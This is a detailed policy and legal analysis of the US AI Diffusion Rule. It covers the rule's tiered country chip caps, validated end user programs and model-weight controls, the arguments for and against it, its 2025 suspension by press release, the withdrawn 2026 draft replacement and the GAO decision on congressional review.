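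Other conditions covered the building and its computers. The company had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the main computer security and staff screening requirements, but the other conditions applied from the start.

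A national applicant also had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and show that it could verify the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested, for example, measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay means the chips are somewhere else. After approval, the company had to report its inventory and customers twice a year and open its records to inspection.

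Universal status was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1, in practice mainly the large American cloud providers. One approval let them build anywhere outside Tier 3, with 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. They had no fixed ceiling in TPP. BIS limited them by share instead:

- At least 75 percent of the company's advanced computing power had to stay in Tier 1 countries.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside Tier 1.
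- An American company had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

The shares applied to all the chips a company owned, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. An American provider with a million H100-equivalents could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. A provider with 100,000 could place only 7,000 in a given Tier 2 country. These limits favored the largest companies. A provider that had reached its limit in a Tier 2 country such as India could add chips there only by adding many more in Tier 1 countries. Winter-Levy explains that officials wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers in Tier 2 and most of the world's computing power to stay in the United States and its closest partners.

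The table compares the main routes into a Tier 2 country.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counted against the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | Any buyer from outside Tier 3 | About 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| License within the allocation | Any buyer from outside Tier 3 | About 50,000 for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| License within a raised allocation | The same buyers, once BIS had listed the country | Up to about 100,000 for the whole country | Yes |
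| National validated end user | An approved company, in one approved country | About 60,000 per company in mid-2025, 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company from Tier 1 | 7 percent of the company's total per country, 25 percent across all of Tier 2 | No |

### The control on model weights

Limits on chips do little good if a buyer can obtain a finished model. BIS therefore created a new control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

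The regulations include an example of how to count. Processing one item of training data takes about two operations for every weight, and correcting the weights afterwards takes about four more. For a model with *N* weights and *D* items of data, the total is therefore:

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

By this formula, a model with one trillion weights would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion items of data. Later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted. If more than 10 percent of the operations involved data generated by another unpublished model, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by training a smaller model mainly on the output of a larger one.

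No existing model met the threshold when BIS announced the rule, according to Winter-Levy. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time.

The license requirement was worldwide, and BIS would presume denial for any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could use the AIA exception to hold model weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if they met security conditions, such as keeping the weights on devices that no other organization used and limiting how fast data could leave any system connected to them, so that a thief could not quickly copy the whole model. Microsoft could have stored a controlled model in its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could not have received the same model under the exception, even at an office in London.

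The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips covered by the EAR. A Malaysian company that trained a model above the threshold on H100s at home would have needed a US license to send its own weights to a partner in Indonesia, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial.

The chip allocation alone would not have kept a Tier 2 country below the threshold. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A cluster of 50,000 would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier, and it expected the leading developers to use many times more computing power by the end of the decade. The cap could therefore keep a country behind the leaders, but not below a fixed level of ability. BIS also directly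 barred validated end users, unless they had permission, from training a controlled model outside Tier 1 or renting out computing power for that purpose to a company from outside Tier 1.

Models with published weights were exempt. BIS judged that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, that none had passed 10^26 operations, and that their benefits, including for safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. A closed model based on an open one was exempt too, unless the developer had added a lot of further training. The limit was 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. (In its explanation of the rule BIS gave the second figure as 2 × 10^25.)

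BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open model, since thieves would have little reason to steal a model when they could download one at least as good. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, and if an open model ever surpassed every closed one, entry 4E091 would cover nothing. A company could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The rule also left a developer free to publish its weights to the entire world even if it could not get a license to send them to one customer in Brazil. BIS accepted this but said the government would keep monitoring the risks of open models.

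The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A company in Brazil or India could still send questions to an American model and receive the answers, because the weights stayed on the provider's computers.

### A Malaysian company that wants 60,000 chips

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule from May 15, 2025, as planned, and a Malaysian company wanted to build a data center near Kuala Lumpur with computing power equal to 60,000 H100s, or about 950 million TPP.

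The low-volume exception would have given it 1,700 chips a year, or 5,100 by the end of 2027. At that rate, filling the data center would have taken 35 years.

The company could have applied for a license, with a presumption of approval, but its order was larger than Malaysia's entire allocation. Even if no other buyer in the country had obtained a license, BIS would have licensed only about 50,000 chips. Three years of low-volume purchases would have brought the total to about 55,000, which is 5,000 short of the order. The company would also have had to share the allocation with competitors. If another Malaysian operator already had licenses for 30,000 chips, only about 20,000 would have been left.

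After that, BIS would have reviewed further applications under a "policy of denial". This was stricter than the presumption of denial for China, which an applicant can in principle overcome, and Perkins Coie took it to mean that BIS would refuse. The company could have waited for chips elsewhere in Malaysia to fail or leave the country, but this would have freed very little of the country's allocation. It could also have watched BIS's planned public dashboard of each country's remaining allocation and applied early.

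The Malaysian government could have solved the problem by giving assurances, which would have raised its allocation to 100,000 chips. The full order would then have fit as long as other buyers had used no more than 40,000. An applicant could have started this process by requesting a higher allocation in its license application and naming the Malaysian officials for Washington to contact. But it could not have made the government agree to American terms on export controls, and it would have had no claim to the extra chips, so a competitor could have obtained licenses for them first.

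National validated end user status would have suited the company best. The ceiling for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, exactly enough for 60,000 H100s, and it would have risen to more than five times that by 2027. The company would not have had to share this allowance. It would have had to remove Chinese chips and networking equipment, disclose its customers, and bring its buildings and staff screening up to the American standard. Any other firm operating the data center would have needed its own approval.

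Even then, the company's eligibility might have depended on its government. One part of the rule made national status available only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement". Under another part, the United States "may" seek assurances before approving a company. Under the stricter wording, no Malaysian company could have qualified, however good its security, until Malaysia and the United States had reached an agreement.

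If all this failed, the company could have rented computing power from an American cloud provider with universal status. To place 60,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit, the provider would have needed about 857,000 worldwide. The Malaysian company could then have run existing models and trained new ones below the 10^26 threshold, but the provider would have needed permission from BIS to let it train a model above that. The provider would also have owned the chips and decided whom to serve.

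### What officials could change

The list of Tier 1 countries was a supplement to the EAR, so BIS could amend it like any other part of the regulations. The rule contained the two criteria for membership, but it did not let countries apply, set a schedule for reconsidering the list or require BIS to explain why it had left a country out. If Poland had tightened its export controls, it would still have had no procedure for asking BIS to reconsider. BIS could have removed a country from Tier 1 as easily as it could have added one. Moving a country into Tier 3 would have had wider effects, because Country Group D:5 also determines which export controls apply to many other goods.

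Officials had even more freedom over assurances. The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks, and BIS would list a country once "the U.S. Government" had decided that its assurances were appropriate. The rule did not say which official had to make that decision or what a government had to promise. The regulation allowed a cap increase of "up to 100%", so officials could have offered one country 20 percent and another the full doubling.

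BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, and it promised not to impose requirements beyond the published ones as a condition of approval. Applicants for national status had no such deadline, and BIS could add requirements according to the risks it saw in their location. Brookings pointed out that nobody could tell which combinations of company and country the regulators would favor. Officials therefore had the most discretion over the route that offered Tier 2 companies by far the most chips, which weakened the claim that the rule had replaced case-by-case decisions with a standard system.

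BIS could also revoke a company's status if the company broke the conditions or if either government withdrew from the arrangement between them. A company that had met every security requirement could therefore lose its supply because of a diplomatic dispute. Universal companies were safer, but they had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, and BIS could require a license for the move or set new conditions for entering the destination country.

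The rule set the country allocation and the ceilings for national companies only through 2027. BIS was to review these figures every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and said it had not set later ones because technology and security conditions were changing. The percentage limits on universal companies had no end date, so an American provider planning a data center in India for 2028 could calculate how many chips it would be allowed to install if the rule stayed the same. An Indian competitor could not, because BIS had not said whether its ceiling would rise, stay at 320,000 or disappear.

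## Objections to the tiers and the case for them

Between January and May 2025, governments in Tier 2 and several large American technology companies pressed the United States to change the AI Diffusion Rule before compliance began. BIS had received 67 comments when it closed the docket in May. The rule's supporters, including the American AI developer Anthropic and some policy researchers, wanted to keep the tiers but conceded more to the critics than the public argument suggested, especially on which countries belonged in Tier 1.

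### What governments in Tier 2 said and did

The European Commission objected on January 13, the day the United States announced the rule. In a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, it called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2. *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a European Parliament briefing for a debate on February 11, lists the seventeen, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, and records members' complaint that the split threatened the EU's single market. The Baltic foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions" in that market in their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*.

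The complaint had a practical basis. A Polish company could not have used the Tier 1 exception even for a data center in Germany, because its headquarters were in Tier 2. A German company moving its own servers from Berlin to Warsaw would have been carrying out a "reexport" under US law, even though there are no customs checks between the two cities. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) also reported fears for plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

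The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) asked BIS to put the whole EU in Tier 1 as a single entity. But EU members issue their own export licenses and run their own security policies, and CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) argues that this lack of unity weakens Europe's position in talks with Washington. BIS may therefore have had good reasons to judge each member state separately, but it did not share them. On February 19 a senior Commission trade official, Leopoldo Rubinacci, told members of the European Parliament that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*. He added that talks were on hold until Washington settled its AI policy.

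Poland and Switzerland may have come close to Tier 1. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, wrote in *America Last* (2025) that a leaked draft had listed 20 favored countries and that these two disappeared before publication. Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence* attributed the restrictions to American companies' wish to protect their lead, an odd explanation because those companies fought the rule hard. India and Israel also complained about their exclusion, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

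### Allies in the same tier as Yemen

Glueck pointed out that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen. BIS could still treat the two differently in practice by approving companies in Israel and refusing them in Yemen. But those decisions were at BIS's discretion, so an Israeli company planning a data center could not count on approval.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) counted more than twenty NATO allies in Tier 2, though there were nineteen. It proposed using the existing Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which had been used to exempt close partners from the 2023 controls. That would have moved Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and Israel into the favored group, along with Singapore, where prosecutors were then pursuing a large case over servers with Nvidia chips. BIS had some reason to want a new list, because the old groups reflect general trust in a government rather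 than the risk that a local reseller will send AI chips to China.

That argument doesn't justify the list BIS chose. Even the Carnegie Endowment, which favored keeping a tier system, wanted to add Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the entire EU to Tier 1 because they presented little risk of smuggling or misuse. When BIS dropped the rule, it too objected to the "second-tier status" of dozens of countries, according to Kharon.

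### One allocation for India and Luxembourg

The uniform allocation of about 50,000 H100s per country came to one chip for every 13 people in Luxembourg and about one for every 29,000 in India. The Semiconductor Industry Association called this inequitable.

The best defense of a uniform cap is that 50,000 chips can train the same model in either country. If BIS was worried about a single dangerous cluster, a country's population was irrelevant. India also had many more potential buyers who could use the low-volume exception, and those purchases did not count toward the cap. A hundred Indian companies could together have bought 170,000 H100s a year that way, though none could have built a large cluster.

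The defense holds for training models but not for everyday use, because a country needs more chips to run models for a billion people than for a few hundred thousand. The cap didn't distinguish between training and use. It was also probably too loose for small countries, where an order for tens of thousands of chips may far exceed local demand and deserves more suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its limit quickly and recommended a higher one. It thought the cap was adequate for most other countries, since most data centers contain far fewer than 50,000 such chips.

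Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or about $23,500 each. At that price, a country would have reached its basic allocation after spending about $1.2 billion on chips over three years. In February 2025, Microsoft announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland. Even if all of that had gone to chips, it would have bought about 30,000 H100s, well within Poland's allocation. Microsoft could also have applied for universal status, under which its chips would not have counted toward the allocation.

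The cap would have constrained a country much more if it wanted to become a regional center for AI. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, a little under half of it outside the United States, and other American companies were also building abroad. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) listed Malaysia's "stranded capacity" among the rule's effects, alongside concerns for India, Brazil and the Middle East.

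Microsoft's main objection was that the rule made customers in Tier 2 countries worry about whether they could buy enough computing power in the future, as its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. A cap can damage customers' confidence long before anyone reaches it. A bank choosing a cloud provider for ten years would care about supply after 2027, and BIS had set no allocation for those years.

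### How many chips were reaching China

The case for a worldwide license requirement rested largely on diversion, but public evidence of its scale consisted mostly of individual cases. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites three main ones:

- Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.
- The news outlet The Information reported that several smuggling operations regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million.
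- A South Korean company sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million in total, to China between 2020 and 2023.

At $23,500 per H100, a $100 million deal would cover about 4,300 chips. The Singapore servers would have held fewer than 16,600, because part of a server's price covers other components. The South Korean chips cost about $226 each, so very few can have been advanced AI chips. Anthropic also mentions a smuggler who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump, but those were ordinary Intel processors.

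These cases show that one operation could smuggle thousands of advanced chips, possibly more than ten thousand. They don't show how many chips were smuggled in total, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

*Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a far larger figure. It cites reports that TSMC had made enough chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for Huawei to build one million Ascend 910C processors. Anthropic lists the 910C at 780 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or 0.79 of an H100. A million of them would equal about 790,000 H100s, nearly sixteen times a Tier 2 country's basic allocation. But country caps would not have prevented this, because Huawei got the dies from the manufacturer and did not need to smuggle finished Nvidia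 chips. BIS dealt with that problem in a separate rule on chip factories.

Oracle considered the fear of diversion unfounded. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) argued that cloud companies own their chips, monitor them and earn money from them, and that a data center large enough to train a leading model uses too much power to hide. This is a good argument for trusting Oracle with more chips, but it hardly applies to the shell companies in Anthropic's account, which buy servers outright and resell them.

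Anthropic and the Carnegie Endowment both thought the rule was too lax toward such buyers. Carnegie proposed cutting the low-volume limit from 1,700 chips to about 300, so that a smuggler would have needed fifteen shell companies instead of three to buy 4,300 H100s in a year. It wanted to double the new limit annually for three years as chips improved. The Semiconductor Industry Association, by contrast, objected that the existing limit was already out of date. Some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years, so a buyer could have bought only about a quarter as many of the newer ones.

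Supporters also argued that chip controls had already slowed China. IAPS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found that only three of 29 known models trained at the scale of GPT-4 were Chinese as of January 2025. Anthropic cites another Epoch finding, that American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese developers only threefold. The timing weakens Anthropic's argument, because the first chip controls came in October 2022, almost a year after the slowdown began. The controls can't have started the slowdown, but they may well have prolonged it, and DeepSeek's founder named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint.

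### Whether buyers would turn to China

The companies most often predicted that the rule would help Chinese suppliers. Before it was published, Oracle's Glueck (2024) wrote in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the proposal would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China. In January 2025 he added that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. The final rule left much more of the market open than that, because it allowed low-volume orders, licenses within the caps and approved data centers. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. It also complained about controls on technology found in gaming PCs, although the rule kept an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

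Smith called the rule a gift to China's AI sector and compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G networks. He also said Beijing was already telling other countries that they could not rely on the United States (Semafor, *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs*, 2025). Critics quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) expected exporters to get tied up in regulations and lose sales to Chinese competitors. The article compared this with China's success in drones after Washington restricted US drone exports.

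The reply is that China had too few chips to sell. Anthropic noted that Huawei's 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that only about 20 percent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects. Low efficiency matters less to a buyer with cheap electricity, but Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was about a twentieth of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers were themselves short of chips. Most Tier 2 countries therefore could not have switched suddenly to Chinese chips.

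A gradual shift to Chinese suppliers was more plausible than a sudden one. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed to Alibaba's expansion overseas and to Huawei's data center in Egypt. Customers can also use Chinese models through Chinese cloud services without importing chips. Glueck's better argument was that sales to foreign customers left short by the caps would fund Huawei's growth, so Beijing would not have to subsidize it. Because this would take years, it is a reason to revisit the caps regularly but a weak reason to abandon them at once.

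### The administrative burden

Oracle and Microsoft disagreed about the security conditions for approved data centers. Microsoft wanted to keep the conditions and remove only the numerical limits. Oracle's Glueck said that FedRAMP High, the US government's cloud security standard, requires data centers to be on territory under US jurisdiction, so no foreign data center complied. If he was right, BIS would have had to waive that requirement or approve no data centers abroad.

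Glueck also criticized the percentage limits on companies with universal status. He argued that three or four countries could use up a provider's whole Tier 2 share and leave the other 140 with nothing, since 25 percent divided by 7 percent is about 3.6. This could happen, but 7 percent was a maximum, so a provider could also have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to drop the 7 percent limit anyway, because it added little security beyond the 25 percent limit and the other conditions.

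The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the exception for chip manufacturing covered development and production but not repair or refurbishment, so a company might have needed a license to fix a server. It also feared that BIS would count the same silicon against the caps several times as the silicon moved between factories in different countries. The manufacturing exception should have prevented most of this repeated counting, since the caps applied to licensed shipments, but any stage that needed a license could still have used up part of a country's allocation.

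It also warned that the universal program would concentrate the market in a few large cloud companies. Patel and colleagues raised the same suspicion in their headline, which includes the phrase "Microsoft Regulatory Capture". Microsoft's support for the security standards fits this reading, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers than a small one.

Several companies also complained that BIS had not consulted them, and Glueck wanted it to withdraw the rule and start again with a formal proposal. Anthropic opposed any pause, saying Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline. The two camps agreed that BIS needed more staff and money. Microsoft and Anthropic both asked for them, and the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS could run the system without them. Scrapping the tiers would not necessarily have reduced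 the workload. The Carnegie Endowment warned that negotiating with each country separately would mean dozens of deals and thousands of licensing decisions.

### Was Tier 2 permanent?

The rule never mentioned the possibility of moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, though it did not declare Tier 2 permanent. It offered ways to get more chips within Tier 2, and most of them depended on an American decision.

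U.S. officials would decide whether to accept a government's assurances or approve a company's application for national status, however well the government or company had prepared. Only the low-volume exception was available to any buyer that met its terms, and it allowed far too few chips for a large data center.

Critics exaggerated when they said the rule made Tier 2 countries a permanent second class, but they were right to complain that nothing a Tier 2 government did on its own would have entitled its country to more chips.

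Anthropic and Carnegie Endowment both proposed a way up, but they disagreed on how clearly to define it. Anthropic suggested letting countries with strong data center security and technology controls change tiers. For countries at high risk of smuggling, it listed three conditions for hosting more than 50,000 chips from US companies:

- align their export controls with those of the United States;
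- act against smuggling and against remote use of the chips by China;
- stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

The Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to say that promotion was possible without specifying what a country would have to do to earn it, so that Washington kept its bargaining power. That would have given governments a reason to make offers, but it would not have met the fairness objection, because a country cannot tell whether it has met a standard it cannot see. Anthropic's conditions are closer to a test that a government could pass, but they would need measurable definitions and a deadline for Washington to respond before a finance ministry could plan around them.

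### Which predictions later events can test

Because BIS never enforced the caps, nobody knows whether India would have reached its limit or whether Malaysian buyers would have turned to Huawei. In August 2025 the EU said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to prevent technology leaks, the South China Morning Post reported. At $23,500 each, $40 billion would buy about 1.7 million H100s, twice the combined basic allocations of the seventeen EU members in Tier 2. The promise is poor evidence against the companies' prediction, since the EU made it in a tariff deal after the United States had stopped enforcing the rule. The deal did let the EU negotiate with Washington on chips as a single bloc, which the Commission had sought in January.

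The warning that the United States would look like an unreliable supplier has held up better, though mainly because of a later decision. When a US licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026, Virkkunen again described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that the United States could withdraw access to frontier models within days and without regard to alliances. Tier 2 governments had raised this worry in 2025, and it persisted after the United States dropped the tiers.

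The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that controls aimed at a few smuggling centers in Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force further rounds of controls. The November 2026 rule named Brazil alongside four Southeast Asian countries. This only partly fits the prediction, because BIS added all five at once, so any smuggling through Brazil was not a response to a license requirement in Malaysia. Whether BIS has to extend the list again will test the prediction.

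Supporters also feared that companies would build their largest data centers abroad. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked that the replacement rule keep incentives for companies to locate most of their training computers in the United States. Anthropic had warned in April 2025 that the country could become a net user of foreign computing power within three to five years.

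## How the rule was suspended in 2025 and repealed in 2026

Opponents of the tiers got most of what they wanted on May 13, 2025, two days before compliance was due. That day, the BIS press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

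### A press release in place of a regulation

BIS wrote that the rule's new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and European governments had been making a similar objection since January. Kessler promised to work with "trusted foreign countries" and keep the technology from adversaries. The release did not name the trusted countries or explain how the administration would pick them, and its objection to a second tier did not commit the administration to treating countries alike.

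BIS issued three guidance documents on China alongside the announcement. They covered the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the possible consequences of allowing people to use American chips to train Chinese AI models, and ways to spot diversion in a supply chain.

Commerce published two versions of the release: a web page dated May 13, which described the rescission as "announced," and a linked PDF dated May 12, which described it as "initiated." The law firm Akin used "initiated" in its May 13 summary. In *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), Akin noted on May 16 that BIS had since published an updated release, so BIS may have changed the word later. A reader of the web page could reasonably have thought the rule was gone, but Commerce later confirmed that the PDF was accurate. It had started a process, and the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations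 until that process ended. BIS said it would formalize the rescission in a regulation, which it took eighteen months to publish, and issue a replacement later.

During that time, the published regulations differed from BIS's practice. An exporter who looked up the rules for H100s found a license requirement for every country, and a control on model weights as well. To learn what BIS would enforce, the exporter had to read that text and disregard whatever the press release had suspended. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) pointed to the rules that BIS had issued between October 2022 and December 2024 as the ones in effect. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* likewise expected Commerce to keep enforcing the existing chip rules strictly, and said officials intended to put curbs on countries that had diverted chips to China, including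 Malaysia and Thailand.

For most sales, it was easy to work out which license requirements remained without the 2025 rule. A shipment to Saudi Arabia had needed a license since 2023 and still did. A shipment to a Swiss company in Zurich had not needed one before the 2025 rule, and BIS would not now ask for one. It was much harder to work out what applied to a shipment to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the 2025 rule had rewritten the older requirement that covered it.

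### The replacement that Commerce withdrew

The government's published list of planned regulations was worded more cautiously than the press release. According to the entry, reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes and write a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad.

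Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reported that by July 2025 the administration was considering not replacing the rule, partly because having no new rule would give Trump more room in trade talks with China. The promised regulation had still not appeared in January 2026. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) described "significant uncertainty" among exporters about how BIS would treat license applications. That month's change to the China policy eased the uncertainty only for certain chips.

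On February 26, 2026, Commerce sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described its contents on March 5 from a document they had seen, and Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, gave further details from Bloomberg's reporting:

- Exporters would have needed US approval to send AI chips anywhere in the world.
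- BIS would have reviewed applications case by case, considering agreements between governments and how much computing power each buyer wanted.
- A foreign firm seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from its government to the United States.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering a demand that the foreign country invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

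The draft resembled the Biden rule more than Commerce admitted. Both started from a worldwide license requirement and relied on government assurances. The main difference was that assurances under the 2025 rule could raise a whole country's allocation to about 100,000 H100s, while the draft would have let a single firm seek that many. The reports mention no national cap or list of favored countries in the draft. But the draft also lacked the 2025 rule's presumption of approval, and it would have made investment in the United States a possible condition of access, which the 2025 rule did not. Foreign buyers could therefore have hoped for more chips, but they would have found it harder to predict whether they would get them.

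Commerce said in response to the reports that it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". It acknowledged internal discussions about formalizing the approach it had used in its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

Commerce withdrew the rule on March 13, fifteen days after submitting it. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. That seems likely, since the White House office gave no reason and Commerce offered no other version. The withdrawal left the press release as the only public statement of what BIS would enforce.

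### The GAO decision

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, tried to bring the press release under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 by asking GAO whether Commerce should have sent it to Congress. Under the act, a rule cannot take effect until the agency has sent it to Congress and the head of GAO. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule under special procedures, including a simple-majority vote in the Senate.

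Commerce answered GAO's questions on January 30, 2026, arguing that the press release was not a final action. Commerce wrote that BIS had used the release only to mark the start of a rulemaking and to tell the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. Commerce relied on a D.C. Circuit test under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

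GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, on May 12, 2026. GAO distinguished the planned rescission of the rule from the order not to enforce it.

GAO agreed with Commerce on the rescission. Commerce had announced a plan to rescind the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out, so Congress had nothing to review yet. GAO cited the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment procedure as an example of those steps, which is a little odd because ECRA exempts BIS from it. But the exemption makes GAO's point stronger, because BIS could have repealed the rule on any day by publishing a single document and had not done so.

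GAO disagreed about the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It found that the order met each part of the definition of a rule that the Congressional Review Act borrows from the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency had issued the order, it applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered, and it set policy for the future. GAO set aside the D.C. Circuit's test because judges use it to decide when a private party can sue, which has no bearing on what Congress may review. In any case, GAO saw nothing preliminary about the order, because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described any later step at which it might change.

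The harder question was whether the order fell under an exception for internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce cited two immigration cases in which GAO had applied that exception: the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" prosecution policy and the end of a program that returned some migrants to Mexico to wait for hearings. GAO replied that immigration law still determined the migrants' rights in those cases, whereas BIS's order had suspended the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had also weakened its own argument by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

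GAO's distinction is weaker than it looks, because the duties in the AI Diffusion Rule also remained law. In 2024 GAO had applied the exception to the Education Department's decision to suspend penalties for twelve months for student borrowers who missed payments. The cases differ because the department kept telling borrowers that they owed the money, interest kept accruing, and penalties were due to return on a known date, whereas Commerce treated its rule as dead. An agency that wants to pause a rule without involving Congress is therefore safer if it sets an end date and insists that the underlying duty continues.

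On May 18 Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The next step would have been a joint resolution of disapproval. According to the law firm Pillsbury, such a resolution cancels the rule if the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The agency then may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorizes it.

Other members of Congress had recently used GAO decisions this way with success. American Action Forum (2025) lists several Interior Department land plans that agencies had not treated as rules until GAO decided they were, including plans for Central Yukon in Alaska and Miles City in Montana. Congress disapproved them and Trump signed the resolutions. But those plans dated from the Biden administration, and Trump welcomed their repeal. Presidents almost never sign a resolution against their own administration's policy, so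 Warren would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Her use of GAO was also unusual for her party. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that congressional Democrats under Obama and Biden had not used GAO against the actions of the preceding Republican administrations.

No one appears to have introduced a disapproval resolution against the press release. The U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), which would disapprove BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule, reached the Senate calendar on April 30, 2026. BIS had submitted that suspension to Congress as a rule, so opponents did not need GAO to establish that it was one.

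A successful resolution would have voided BIS's blanket promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it might have changed little, because BIS could still have declined to bring individual cases or repealed the rule. For exporters, the more important part of the GAO decision was its confirmation that the rule was still legally in effect.

### Whether Chinese companies abroad could buy chips freely

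The 2023 headquarters-based requirement, which covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, caused the most trouble. BIS had first put it in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular kinds of buyers. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into section 742.6, which contained the new worldwide license requirement. The move made sense at the time because a license requirement for every buyer abroad would also cover Chinese subsidiaries.

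Then BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters could not tell whether the older control still applied.

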